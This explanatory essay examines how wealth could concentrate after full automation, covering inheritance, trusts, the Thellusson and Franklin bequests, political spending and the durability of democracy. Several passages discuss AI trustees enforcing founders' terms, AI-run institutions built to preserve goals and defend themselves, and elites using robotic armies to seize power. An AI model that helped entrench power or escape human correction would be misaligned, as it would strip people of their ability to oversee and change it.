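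Children might also slow the growth of a fortune before heirs divide it. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models parents who work less to raise children and so save less. Owners who live on capital would lose no income by taking time to raise children, and a robot nanny would free that time anyway.

Heirs who each want to live as their parents did are a bigger problem. Beren (2024), a blogger writing on inheritance law, points out that division shrinks each share and multiplies the households living off the fortune. Suppose an owner with $100 million earns 5 per cent, spends $3 million a year and reinvests the other $2 million. A single heir with the same habits keeps the fortune growing. Four heirs receive $25 million each, which earns $1.25 million a year. If each spends $3 million a year, the money runs out in about 11 years. At a 30 per cent return, each share would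 earn $7.5 million a year and nobody would run out, though the fortune would still be in four parts.

### Marriage and single heirs

The formula assumes that husband and wife are equally rich. If an heir marries someone with nothing, the couple has one fortune to divide instead of two, so 1/n replaces 2/n in the formula. Two children then halve the family's standing in each generation, as four children do when both parents are equally rich. This is why Alexander says that four children quarter a tycoon's fortune, while the table shows them halving it.

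A dynasty gains as much from a rich son-in-law as from halving the number of its grandchildren. Past aristocrats understood this. Beren notes that land often yielded only 1 or 2 per cent of its price and was hard to buy, so marrying an heiress enlarged an estate much faster than saving did. Divorce divides fortunes, but it becomes less common as fewer people marry.

Leaving everything to one child protects a fortune more directly. Beren argues that low birth rates now have the same effect regardless of inheritance law, because an only child inherits everything from both parents. This puts wealth in fewer hands, but it doesn't by itself make the rich richer relative to others. If every couple has one child and people marry partners as rich as themselves, inheritance per head doubles for rich and poor alike. The rich gain ground only if their families shrink faster than other people's. Marriage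 across classes narrows the gap, because each child inherits the combined wealth of a rich parent and a poorer one.

Single-heir inheritance would be harsher in an automated economy. A younger son who inherited no land could once join the army or the church. If work pays almost nothing, siblings left out of the will would have no comparable way to support themselves, so parents might be reluctant to exclude them.

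### Longer lives and earlier gifts

Beren suggests that longer lives help fortunes last, because owners die less often and good managers have more time to compound. That is true only while lifespans are rising. If everyone lived to 120 and had children at 30, each owner would still die 30 years after the previous one. Having children later would lengthen that interval. With 50 years between generations, a family with four children needs a growth gap of only 1.4 points to hold its place, compared with 2.3 points at 30 years.

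Longer lives do change who holds the money at any moment. At 120, a parent would have children of 90, grandchildren of 60 and great-grandchildren of 30, none of them earning much. Trammell and Patel say the gap could grow "to comical proportions", with people orders of magnitude richer in their last decades than for most of their lives. If parents give a daughter 1 per cent of their fortune when she is 30, she invests it as they invest theirs, and she inherits the rest when she is 90, the inheritance makes her a hundred times richer.

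Parents could prevent this by giving earlier, and Trammell and Patel half expect them to. Giving early doesn't weaken the dynasty if the child reinvests as much as the parents would have. But it gives a spendthrift child more years to lose the money, which is one reason parents may prefer to keep it or put it in a trust that limits the child's spending.

If owners never died, their fortunes would not have to pass to heirs, and someone who owned a tenth of the world could keep it forever. Alexander imagines a world a thousand years after the transition, in which 8 billion people from before it live alongside 92 billion born since. Even the poorest of the older group would have a lead, because they would have been saving a basic income for longer.

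The size of that lead depends heavily on how the basic income grows. If investments return 30 per cent a year and the payment stays at $50,000, a person who starts saving half of it 20 years after someone else will always have about 1/190 as much. If each year's payment is instead a constant fraction of all wealth, and savings grow as fast as total wealth does, both people add the same share of total wealth to their savings each year. When the first has been saving for a century, the second has been saving for 80 years and has 80 per cent as much. A transfer that keeps pace with wealth does for later generations roughly what wages do today, but it has to be funded by taxing owners or giving the public a stake in the machines.

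### Why people leave bequests

How much of a fortune reaches the next generation also depends on whether its owner wants to leave a bequest. Kopczuk and Lupton (2007), in *To Leave or Not to Leave*, studied nearly 1,600 retired single Americans aged about 70 or more, using surveys from 1995 to 2000. They estimated how much someone with a given wealth, pension and life expectancy would spend with no wish to leave a bequest, and looked for people who spent less. About three-quarters behaved as if they wanted to leave one, and those people spent about 25 per cent less on average.

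Kopczuk and Lupton estimate that older single people will leave 78 per cent of their net wealth when they die. They attribute a little over half of that to a wish to leave bequests, and the rest to money people had kept in case they lived longer. Lee Lockwood studied retirees' purchases of long-term care insurance as well as their saving, and found that models without a bequest motive fit both badly.

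The bequest motive seems to have little to do with devotion to a dynasty. People without children often behaved as though they had the motive, and having children was only a weak sign of it. Kopczuk and Lupton's method can't separate a wish to leave money from a liking for wealth itself or the status it brings. In other research they review, parents did not cut their gifts when their children's incomes rose, though parents who cared mainly about their children's welfare would be expected to. Rich people whose estates faced tax made little use of gifts during their lives, even though gifts would have reduced the tax.

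The patient families in Ramsey's and Becker's models plan as if they would live for ever, and most real parents apparently don't. A person who likes to die rich accumulates just as well for one lifetime, but the heir may not share that taste. The evidence on real parents also suggests that old owners will be slow to hand wealth over before they die, however rich they become. It comes from people with about $180,000 each on average, though, so it may have little bearing on billionaires. Some billionaires don't want a dynasty. Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs, will not pass her fortune to her children, according to City Journal.

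### How much wealth people inherit now

Economists have long disagreed about how much wealth comes from inheritance. Kopczuk and Lupton report that in 1981 Kotlikoff and Summers attributed as much as 46 per cent of US household wealth to bequests, while in 1988 Modigliani put the figure at 17 per cent. They differed partly on whether to count the growth of money after someone inherits it. Using another method, which counts all transfers between generations, Kotlikoff and Summers reached about 81 per cent. Most studies that use data on individual households find between 15 and 31 per cent.

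Among the very rich, inheritance is growing but does not yet dominate. UBS (2026) counted 3,302 billionaires with a combined $19.7 trillion. Of these, 2,301 had made their own fortunes and held more than two-thirds of the wealth. The number from families that had been rich for more than one generation rose from 860 to 1,001 in a year. Social Mag's *Héritage : le monde compte désormais plus de 1 000 milliardaires* (2026) cautions that this increase is not a count of new inheritances, since rising share prices also push heirs past the billion mark. The share of billionaires who came from such families rose only slightly, from 29.5 to 30.3 per cent.

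In 2025, 91 heirs inherited $297.8 billion, an average of about $3.3 billion each, according to UBS (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that fifteen of them belonged to two German pharmaceutical families. Each of the fifteen became a billionaire even though the family fortunes were divided. UBS expected billionaires' children to inherit at least $5.9 trillion over the following 15 years.

Most families have far less to pass on. According to official figures quoted by Social Mag, 41 per cent of households in France had received an inheritance by early 2024 and 20 per cent had received a gift. The World Economic Forum's *Why Piketty is wrong about inheritance* (2014) argues that modest inheritances can still narrow relative gaps in wealth. If someone with $10,000 inherits $10,000 and someone with $10 million inherits $5 million, the richer person goes from having 1,000 times as much to 750 times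 as much.

That works because the poorer heir had $10,000 from work and got something from a parent who had also worked. Trammell and Patel point out that about a quarter of Americans now have no net wealth or owe more than they own. If wages disappeared, their children would inherit nothing and have no pay to save.

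## Trusts, foundations and other ways of binding heirs

Families that do have something to pass on face a different danger, because one careless generation can lose it all. Suppose each generation has a 30 per cent chance of squandering the fortune. The chance that it survives ten generations is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent. If the family can cut the risk of squandering it to 1 per cent a generation, the chance of survival rises to about 90 per cent.

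| Chance of squandering, per generation | Survives 5 generations | Survives 10 | Survives 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A few well-protected families could slowly come to own most of the wealth. Suppose they start with 1 per cent of it and have a 1 per cent chance of losing their fortunes in each generation, while everyone else has a 30 per cent chance. Lost fortunes go to the surviving owners in proportion to what they already have. The protected families would then own 24 per cent of all wealth after ten generations, or roughly 300 years, and 91 per cent after twenty.

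Trammell and Patel therefore expect automation to increase both investment in what they call "commitment technology" and the share of income that goes to the people who use it. They advise anyone who reaches the top of the wealth distribution to "tie your hands and the hands of your inheritors".

### What a device has to do

The usual way to bind heirs is a trust. An owner transfers property to trustees, who hold legal title to it but must manage it for other people, the beneficiaries, on terms the owner wrote.

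To preserve a family's share of total wealth, the terms of a trust have to limit what the heirs spend as well as protect the capital. Many family settlements gave each heir all the income and only stopped them from selling the estate. If an estate stays the same size while total wealth grows by 3 per cent a year, its share halves about every 23 years. If the estate earns a 5 per cent return, the heirs can spend only two-fifths of the income without reducing its share.

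The trustees also have to keep the property in one pool to protect the fortune from division. But if every descendant has four children, after five generations each heir receives only about a thousandth of the payments and has a strong reason to break up the pool.

Heirs who can't touch the capital may borrow against their future payments, and the lenders will try to collect from the trust. American courts generally let a founder forbid this with a spendthrift clause, but English courts generally don't. Heirs can also try to end the trust. In England, beneficiaries who are all adults and all agree can usually make the trustees hand over the property. American courts usually won't allow this if it would defeat an important purpose of the founder.

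Finally, a trust meant to last for generations needs a succession of trustees to carry out its terms. They charge fees and get to know the heirs. If a trustee pays one heir too much, the other living beneficiaries are best placed to complain, but they may be hoping for the same favour, and the people who lose most haven't been born.

### Entail and the rule against perpetuities

Landowners bound their heirs long before most fortunes consisted of shares. An entail fixed who would inherit an estate, often the eldest son in each generation, and barred each holder from selling it or leaving it to anyone else. Most Western countries abolished entails one to two centuries ago.

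By the end of the Middle Ages, English judges let the holder of an entailed estate turn it into ordinary property through a sham lawsuit. Families responded with the strict settlement. The father held the estate only for his lifetime, and his eldest son stood to inherit it under an entail that the son couldn't fully break without his father's help. When the son came of age, his father offered him an allowance in return for settling the estate on the next generation in the same way. The arrangement lasted only as long as each new heir agreed to renew it.

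Scottish entails were much stronger than English ones. Lord Brougham, then Lord Chancellor, said in 1831 that Scots law let owners tie up property "for ever and ever", according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010). Parliament brought the Scottish rules closer to the English ones in 1848.

Scottish judges would still refuse to enforce an arrangement they found outrageous. In the 1740s John M'Culloch of Barholm put the rents from his land into a trust that was to run for 60 years after he and his wife had both died. The trustees were to use most of the rents to buy more land for later descendants, while his living heirs got a small allowance. In 1752 the court unanimously struck down the scheme, objecting that the heirs would starve while the estate grew.

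English judges developed the rule against perpetuities in the 1680s, in a case about the Dukes of Norfolk. Under this rule, a gift to a future owner is valid only if it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the giver made it. If the youngest person named is a baby who lives to 90, the property can stay tied up for 111 years. In 1964 Parliament allowed a fixed period of up to 80 years as an alternative.

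The rule against perpetuities limited how long an owner could keep any heir from taking full control, but it did not stop trustees from reinvesting all the income until then.

### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson came to England in 1760 with a legacy of £12,000 and made a fortune in banking, insurance, sugar and the slave trade. He died in 1797 with about £800,000. He left his widow more than £2,000 a year, gave legacies to his six children, and put the remainder, about £600,000, into a trust. That was more than the £500,000 the British government had borrowed from the Bank of England seven years earlier.

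Thellusson's trustees had to invest the income in more land until the last of a group of his male descendants died. The group included his sons, his grandsons and the children of any grandsons who died before him, as long as they were alive or in the womb during his lifetime. It had nine members, including unborn twins. After the last of them died, the trustees would split the property into three parts and give one to the eldest male descendant of each son. Nobody alive when Thellusson died could receive a share.

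The report of the first lawsuit contains the forecast that caused the alarm, which was that the trust would hold more than £19 million if the last of the group lived for 70 years and the money earned 5 per cent. Other calculations gave much higher figures.

The family sued within nine months. In 1799 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Loughborough, called the will "unkind" and "illiberal", but held it lawful because it complied with the rule against perpetuities. The House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed in 1805. By then Loughborough had changed the law for everyone else with a bill "to prevent the effects of posthumous avarice". He told Parliament that several lawyers already had instructions to draw up similar wills, and Lord Hawkesbury warned that one person might hold so much property that it endangered the state. The bill passed by 50 votes to 3.

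The Accumulations Act 1800 allowed trustees to accumulate income for only one of four periods. These were the giver's lifetime, the 21 years after their death, the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb at that death, and the childhood of anyone who would be receiving the income if they were old enough. At 5 per cent a year, money grows about 2.8-fold in 21 years and 30-fold in 70. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own trust.

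The last of the nine died in 1856. When litigation over the estate ended in 1859, a little more than half a million pounds remained.

Much of the forecast had been unrealistic from the start. According to Brougham, the estate's income was nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, or about 3.3 per cent of its value. Reinvested in full at that rate, £600,000 would have become about £4 million by 1856, compared with nearly £11 million at 5 per cent.

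Legal costs took some of the rest. Over six decades the family's lawsuits produced more than 950 court orders, and the Commission cites an estimate that they cost £150,000. In *Maybe my father's Dickens tale wasn't fiction after all*, James Thellusson (2025), a descendant, puts the cost at £176,000 and argues that the case helped to inspire the endless lawsuit in Dickens's *Bleak House*. But even if the trust had paid £176,000 on its first day, the remainder would have grown to nearly £3 million at 3.3 per cent a year.

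The estate had hardly grown by 1831, when Brougham said it was worth less than £500,000 and brought in little more than £22,000 a year. He blamed the Court of Chancery, which handled disputes over trusts. Its judges usually would not settle one doubtful point about an estate without taking over the management of the whole estate, so the court probably cost the estate well more than the lawyers' bills. In 1833 Parliament let the family draw on the income for the first time, which left less to reinvest.

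### Benjamin Franklin's two hundred years

The French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour wrote a parody in 1785 about a man who leaves a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. Benjamin Franklin wrote to thank him for the idea, according to the newspaper columnist DeLeon (1993). Franklin died in 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia.

Franklin required the cities to lend the money at 5 per cent to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship. He calculated that each fund would hold £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, producing £4,061,000 for the city and its state to share. His arithmetic was sound, since £1,000 at 5 per cent grows to about £131,500 in a century.

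The table compares his forecasts with what happened, converting pounds at DeLeon's rate of $4,444 for £1,000. The final amounts come from DeLeon, Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* and the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts' *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993).

| Fund and period | Starting sum | Franklin's forecast | Result | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
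| Boston, to 1891 | $4,444 | $582,000 | $391,000 | 4.6% |
| Philadelphia, to 1907 | $4,444 | $582,000 by 1891 | $172,350 | 3.2% |
| Boston, from 1893 to the 1990s | about $68,500 | $18 million | $4.6 million | 4.4% |
| Philadelphia, from 1907 to the 1990s | about $39,300 | $18 million | $2.3 million | 4.8% |

Over its first century, Franklin's Boston fund grew only 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than the 5 per cent he had projected, but that left it a third smaller than he had expected.

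The loans caused part of the shortfall. Borrowers' defaults drained the funds in the mid-19th century, according to TIME's *Ben's Bad Calculation*. Apprenticeship was also dying out, and Boston made its last loan to a married apprentice around 1886. Boston put most of its money into an investment fund. Philadelphia kept lending to individuals, mainly through home mortgages in the last 50 years.

People tried to redirect the money well before the 200 years were up. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature voted to end the Boston trust early and give the proceeds to a technical school, a plan that an official commission had justified partly by the Soviet lead in science after Sputnik. The law needed approval from the state's highest court, which refused in 1960. The judges held that Franklin had wanted both to lend to apprentices and to make a gift to the city and state on the two-hundredth anniversary.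 A 1977 bill would have sent the money to Boston University, but the judges advised that it was unconstitutional because the power to redirect charitable gifts belongs to the courts. In 1993 the technical school tried to revive the 1958 law and lost.

In Philadelphia the mayor suggested spending the money on a party starring the singers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. A judge instead directed most of it towards helping high school graduates enter trades, crafts and applied sciences. The city's science museum, which had grown out of the first payment in 1907, received another $850,000, according to The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story*.

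Franklin's funds did far better than Thellusson's, although Franklin also assumed too high a return. Unlike Thellusson, he didn't have disinherited children in court for 60 years. His bequests were too small to frighten anyone, while the prospect of one banking family holding £19 million alarmed people who knew how easily money bought land and seats in Parliament. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a private trust attracts more attempts to break it as it comes closer to succeeding.

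### How the limits loosened

The 1800 Act stayed largely in force for more than two centuries, in Britain and many other countries. England abolished its version for most new trusts with a 2009 Act, and Ireland repealed its own at about the same time. South Africa has no such rule. Countries had a commercial motive to relax the limits, because trusts bring work to lawyers, banks and investment managers. A report to Jersey's government, quoted by the Scottish Law Commission, describes a growing number of jurisdictions competing for this business.

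American states compete in the same way. Several have abolished the rule against perpetuities or stretched the permitted period to centuries, which allows what lawyers call dynasty trusts. Federal tax gives families a reason to want them. The United States taxes large estates at death, and it also taxes transfers that skip a generation, so a grandparent can't avoid a round of tax by leaving money directly to grandchildren. But money put into a trust within a person's exemption can grow and support later generations without facing either tax for as long as the trust lasts. A 40 per cent tax at each of four deaths would leave 13 per cent of a fortune, while a trust within the exemption would keep all of it.

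The exemption covers only a small part of a billionaire's wealth, but everything the sheltered money earns is also exempt from the tax. Most dynasty trusts are only a few decades old, so nobody has seen how well one works with hundreds of beneficiaries or under a hostile legislature.

The Scottish Law Commission thought in 2010 that the original reasons for limiting trusts had mostly lapsed. Parliament had feared that trustees would build up huge landed estates and matching political and economic power, which the Commission no longer saw as a valid concern. It also noted that long trusts once kept property in poor uses because trustees had little freedom to invest, and that modern trustees have that freedom. Both judgements look weaker under full automation, because a trust that can buy shares in everything compounds much better than one that must buy farmland, and its share of wealth could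 then keep rising.

The Commission kept one objection, to dead-hand control, the lawyers' term for a person unduly restricting what later generations can do with property. It proposed that, after an initial period of immunity, Scotland's highest civil court could alter a trust if circumstances had materially changed.

Wealthy people can also bypass their heirs by leaving money to a foundation. A charitable foundation has no family members with a legal claim to its money, so nobody can sue for a share of it as Thellusson's children did. Trammell and Patel expect foundations and charitable trusts, especially those committed to spending slowly, to receive a growing share of income. American law makes most foundations pay out about 5 per cent a year, but one that earned 30 per cent would still grow by about 25 per cent a year.

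Foundations have usually spent their money rather than hoarded it. On the podcast with Patel, Trammell gave this as one reason people who accumulated wealth in the past did not take over the economy. A founder who wants the fortune to grow forever has to entrust it to people whose job is to give it away.

### Trustees that do not die

Patel suggested that rich people hand over their fortunes near the end of their lives partly because they care more about accumulating wealth than about their children having it. Their children are often worse at managing it. He thought accumulation could continue if owners lived much longer or found a way to "align their trust" with it.

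Founders who want to bind their heirs could use an AI as trustee. Trammell and Patel point out that it may be much easier to commit an AI to a policy than to commit a person to one. An AI trustee would not retire, grow fond of an heir or need a salary large enough to make bribes unattractive. It could check every request for money against the founder's terms with the same care. Trusts normally need a person or a company to hold the property, so at first an AI would probably have to act through one.

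An AI trustee might also be cheap. A human manager who charges 1 per cent of the fortune a year reduces a 5 per cent return to 4, and after a century the fortune is 38 per cent of what it would have been without the fee.

AI monitoring would help heirs who want to limit one another's spending. Four siblings might agree that nobody will spend more than 1 per cent of the family fortune a year. Today each would have to trust the other three, or sue them after the money had gone. An AI with access to all their accounts could notice a breach within minutes, and the family could authorise it to stop further payments. Trammell and Patel discuss AI monitoring and commitment as a way for governments to enforce tax agreements on one another, so the same tools could help governments tax fortunes as well as help families preserve them.

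Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman take the idea much further in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed statement of someone's goals for as long as anyone wanted, because computers can store many copies and correct errors by comparing them. People could also build institutions out of AI systems that pursue those goals competently. Designers could check the systems for drift and restore an earlier version if they found any. In situations that nobody foresaw, the institution could consult a simulation of the founder's mind, if that technology existed. Such an institution would avoid the drift that occurs in human institutions because each generation of staff has to learn the founder's purpose afresh.

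Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions or even trillions of years, but only if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. A family trust has no army, and it owns only what a government lets it own.

### Courts, legislatures and locked-in mistakes

An incorruptible trustee protects a fortune from the heirs but not from the state. Suppose the trustee cuts the risk that heirs squander the fortune from 30 per cent a generation to 1 per cent, but each generation also brings a 10 per cent chance that a government confiscates it or rewrites the trust's terms. The chance that the fortune lasts ten generations then rises from 1 per cent to 32 per cent. With the trustee but no political risk, it would be 90 per cent.

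Judges undid M'Culloch's scheme, and Parliament released income from Thellusson's trust after 36 years. Yet Massachusetts judges twice protected Franklin's wishes against elected politicians, decades after the last apprentice had taken a loan. How well a trust can resist change therefore depends heavily on where it is, and founders can choose among places that compete for trust business. Trammell also expects the practice of reserving lawmaking and judging for humans to be temporary, because AI-run political systems may prove more efficient and displace human-run ones. If that happens, the security of old fortunes will depend on what those systems are instructed to protect.

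A trustee that always follows the trust's terms also preserves the founder's mistakes. Thellusson ordered his trustees to buy land, which earned far less than the 5 per cent return that had alarmed Parliament. If none of his sons had a male descendant when the trust ended, the whole estate was to go to a fund for paying off the national debt, but the government closed that fund in the 1820s, three decades earlier. Franklin assumed that there would always be apprentices, but apprenticeship later declined.

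Giving the trustee discretion would avoid such failures, but the trustee would have to guess what the founder wanted. Boston and Philadelphia read the same instructions from Franklin differently. Boston tried to limit risk and make the fund grow, while Philadelphia tried to keep lending to individuals. Bruce Yenawine, a historian who spent years studying the two funds, told DeLeon that Philadelphia's approach was closer to what Franklin wanted. A simulation of Franklin might have settled the question, but it would also have kept any opinion the real Franklin would have dropped had he lived to see the 20th century.

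Some trust purposes become obsolete much sooner than others. Helping young married tradesmen stopped making sense within a century, but an instruction to reinvest everything in whatever grows fastest never goes out of date and needs almost no interpretation. A trust with only that instruction would be the simplest kind for an AI to run, and the heirs would never receive anything from it.

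## How concentrated ownership could become lasting power

A trust can reinvest its income for centuries only while the law allows it, and legislatures have intervened when a private fortune looked too large. Many people worry that the biggest owners could gain enough influence over governments to stop legislatures from intervening.

One fear is that concentrated wealth and political power will reinforce each other. The owners of machines would receive most of a country's income and spend part of it on elections, lobbying and the media. Governments would need fewer workers and soldiers, so ordinary people would have less bargaining power. Legislators would then pass laws that favour large fortunes, which would grow faster and leave their owners with more to spend on politics. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) says he thinks the United States already works somewhat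 like this. He calls the concentration of wealth there both a cause and an effect of policies such as low taxes on capital and weak enforcement of competition law. He also argues that a fall in labour's share of income speeds up this process, because the income that workers lose goes to the owners of capital, most of which belongs to a few people.

Even a small legal advantage could speed up concentration. In the earlier example, an owner with 1 per cent of all wealth, growing 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, needed about 230 years to own half. If a new law exempts that owner from a yearly 1 per cent wealth tax that everyone else pays, the gap widens to 3 points and the time falls to about 150 years.

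### Slow accumulation or sudden seizure

A small group could also take power quickly. Rulers have always relied on soldiers and police who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Trammell and Patel point out that an elite with a robotic army could suppress a revolution without popular support. The elite would need control over the robots' instructions, and wealth is only one way to get it. A president, a general or the head of the company that writes the robots' software might be better placed to gain it than the richest heir.

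Gradually turning wealth into lasting power takes decades, and every step can be legal. The steps also show up in tax records and campaign accounts, and voters can reverse any of them as long as their votes count. Voters might never get that chance after a sudden seizure of power.

Concentrated wealth and a coup could each lead to the other. Someone who owned most of the robot factories would find a coup easier. But people who took power by force could confiscate old fortunes as easily as protect them, so rich families also have reason to fear a coup.

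### What money buys in politics

In 2024, 300 American billionaires and their immediate families put $3 billion into federal races, about 19 per cent of all spending, according to New York Times figures cited in Common Dreams' *‘Astonishing Stat’*. For the 2026 midterms, Welch (2026), in *Billionaires Buying Elections*, counted $1.7 billion from 170 billionaire families by late August. Welch's organisation, which campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, calculates that billionaires' political spending has risen 53-fold since 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision opened the way to unlimited donations. Brunet (2026), in *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors*, found that over the same period labour disappeared from the top 40 donors while the cryptocurrency industry surged.

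These sums are tiny compared with the donors' fortunes. American billionaires held $7.9 trillion in late 2025, according to Oxfam's *Billionaires 4,000 times more likely to hold political office than ordinary people*, so $3 billion is about 0.04 per cent of their wealth. Spending 1 per cent would come to five times the cost of the entire 2024 federal campaign. Perhaps they don't spend more because they doubt it would buy more influence. They also disagree with one another. Of the families in Welch's count, 113 gave mostly to Republicans and 45 mostly to Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *172 Billionaire Families Have Spent Record $1.7 Billion on 2026 Midterms*.

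Some of the money goes to politicians who would change the rules on wealth. Billionaires spent about $47 million supporting Tim Sheehy, who won a Senate seat in Montana in 2024 and has co-sponsored a proposal to abolish the federal estate tax. But donors often choose candidates who already agree with them, and Montana leans strongly Republican, so Sheehy might have won and voted the same way without their money. The families of the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have spent $149 million on the 2026 elections, partly through a group that opposes strict regulation of AI.

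More than 11 per cent of the world's billionaires have held or sought political office, according to Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts's *Billionaire Politicians* (2023). The rate is 3.7 per cent in the United States, 21.3 per cent in Russia and 36.4 per cent in China, according to the politics site Good Authority. In an autocracy, a billionaire may take office to show loyalty and reduce the risk of losing everything. Oxfam estimates that billionaires worldwide are 4,000 times as likely as other people to hold office, but that figure therefore includes some who steer governments and some who are trying to placate them.

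Oxfam also reports that billionaires own more than half of the largest media companies and all the main social media companies. Owners differ in how much they use this power. Vincent Bolloré has turned the French channel CNews into something like Fox News, but the Los Angeles Times, owned by the billionaire Patrick Soon-Shiong, reported how much other billionaires had spent to defeat a tax on themselves.

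Oxfam reports that democratic backsliding, such as the undermining of courts or elections, is seven times more likely in highly unequal countries. This is a correlation. Weak courts and corrupt officials can make a country both unequal and undemocratic, so we can't conclude that reducing inequality would cut the risk by a similar factor.

### A vote on a billionaire tax

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of the state's billionaires. One committee raised more than $333 million to defeat it, and opponents outspent supporters ten to one, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave more than $130 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026). Voters rejected the tax, with 52 per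 cent against. They narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on people's financial assets and can be undone only by another ballot measure.

The campaign was cheap for the billionaires as a group. The tax's supporters expected it to raise $100 billion, but a Stanford study estimated about $30 billion, because billionaires who had already left the state had taken some $540 billion out of the tax's reach, according to CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax*. Even at $30 billion, the $333 million campaign cost only about 1 per cent as much as the tax would have. If the campaign raised the chance of defeating the tax by just 10 percentage points, it saved billionaires $3 billion on average, nine times what it cost.

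Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won* reports that about 80 people gave money to fight a tax on roughly 200, and that for months two dozen of them or their representatives held weekly calls in which they pressed one another to contribute more. Each donor would have liked the others to pay. More concentrated ownership would make such a campaign easier to fund, because someone who held half of the taxable wealth would gain from paying for the whole campaign alone.

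A single 5 per cent levy would have done little to stop fortunes compounding, since a fortune growing by 5 per cent a year makes up the loss in about a year. Proposition 42 matters more in the long run because it rules out the yearly taxes that could permanently limit the largest fortunes.

Money was only one reason Proposition 40 lost. Governor Gavin Newsom, the state's medical association and a large teachers' union all opposed it, and some of them argued that it would drive taxpayers away. Voters also rejected Proposition 41, another measure that billionaires had backed to undermine the tax, and made a temporary surcharge on high incomes permanent. Voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income over $1 million.

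In an earlier Californian campaign in 2022, gambling companies spent nearly $170 million on a measure to legalise online sports betting. It had won 16 per cent of the vote when the Los Angeles Times' *Money for nothing and other tales of how California propositions fared* (2022) reported the count. Opponents had spent $245 million. Spending seems to work better for defeating proposals than for passing them, although the backers of Proposition 42 succeeded by presenting it as protection for everyone's savings. If existing law already lets owners' fortunes grow, they may only need to defeat proposals that would change it.

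### Why elites needed everyone else

Workers could still outvote billionaires, but it isn't obvious why people with power would keep holding elections they might lose. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote largely because refusing it had become dangerous. Industrial workers lived close together in cities, where they could strike and riot. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform of 1832, reportedly said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

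Elites also had something to gain. Factory owners benefited from tax-funded schools because they needed workers who could read. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on the rise of democracy, adds that governments needed mass armies. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when leaders were asking people to fight and to pay higher taxes. Democracies may then have lasted because they prospered. One study in the review found that income per head rises by about 20 per cent after a country becomes democratic.

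Ben Garfinkel, whom Trammell and Patel cite, argued in 2021 that automation would remove many of the conditions that support democracy. If machines did the work and the fighting, strikes and refusals to serve in the army would no longer threaten those in power. Most people would live on welfare payments and might vote to take much more from the owners. That would give the owners a stronger reason to cancel elections, and the public would be less able to stop them. Democracy has been common for only about two centuries of the roughly 5,000 years that states have existed.

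L Rudolf L applies similar reasoning to governments of every kind. Since the Industrial Revolution, a state that wanted to be powerful has had to educate its people and give them some freedom, because it depended on their work and ideas. Once machines supply both, money spent on people no longer makes the state stronger. A government could still be generous, but competition with other states would no longer give it a reason to be.

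Von Knebel reviews the argument that elites tolerate democracy when they can move their capital abroad, because this limits how much voters can take from them. Automated factories would be easier to relocate than today's, since they could run without a local workforce. Owners might therefore see no need to abolish elections, because the largest fortunes could stay out of voters' reach, much as $540 billion had left California before anyone voted.

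### The power to destroy

Trammell and Patel accept that people would lose the power to halt production, but they think the power to do damage could replace it, since governments must also listen to people who can do enough harm. AI may make biological weapons easier to build, and they imagine a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay $100,000 a year. They hope that people could keep a milder version of this power, enough to demand a say in laws and the division of resources. They compare this to people going to the gym once work no longer kept them fit.

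A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people could lose control of society little by little, objected in the comments under their essay. Human control of the state depends on people doing its thinking, staffing its army and police, and being able to revolt or vote. According to the commenter, automation would weaken all of these at roughly the same time as it reduced labour's share of income. Biological weapons would do little harm to a state that ran on machines, and if such threats did work, governments would see a large, free population as a danger and might want to shrink it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, credits an objection of this kind to the researcher Jan Kulveit and agrees with it.

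The objection is strongest once machines run the state. Before then, politicians, judges and owners would still be people who could catch a disease. But even then, a virus is a poor bargaining tool. Workers can strike for a day, hurt one employer and go back when they get a better offer. Someone who releases a virus will probably kill neighbours first and has nothing left to bargain with.

The evidence on guns is no more reassuring. Von Knebel cites research that found little correlation between civilian gun ownership and democracy. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people under Muammar al-Qaddafi, yet they needed NATO's air force to overthrow him. Some scholars reply that armed citizens don't have to win, because they only have to make repression expensive. But automated repression would be cheaper, and no soldier would die carrying it out. The power to switch off some of the machines would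 be more like a strike than a virus is, and one proposal for spreading control of capital includes that power.

### People whom nobody needs at work

Rich countries already support millions of people whose labour the economy doesn't need. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that essentially every developed country pays large sums to elderly, disabled and destitute people. Rich taxpayers help to sustain this system because their taxes fund the courts that punish tax evaders, and each of them pays partly to avoid that punishment. Trammell and Ho see no inherent reason why this would have to stop after automation.

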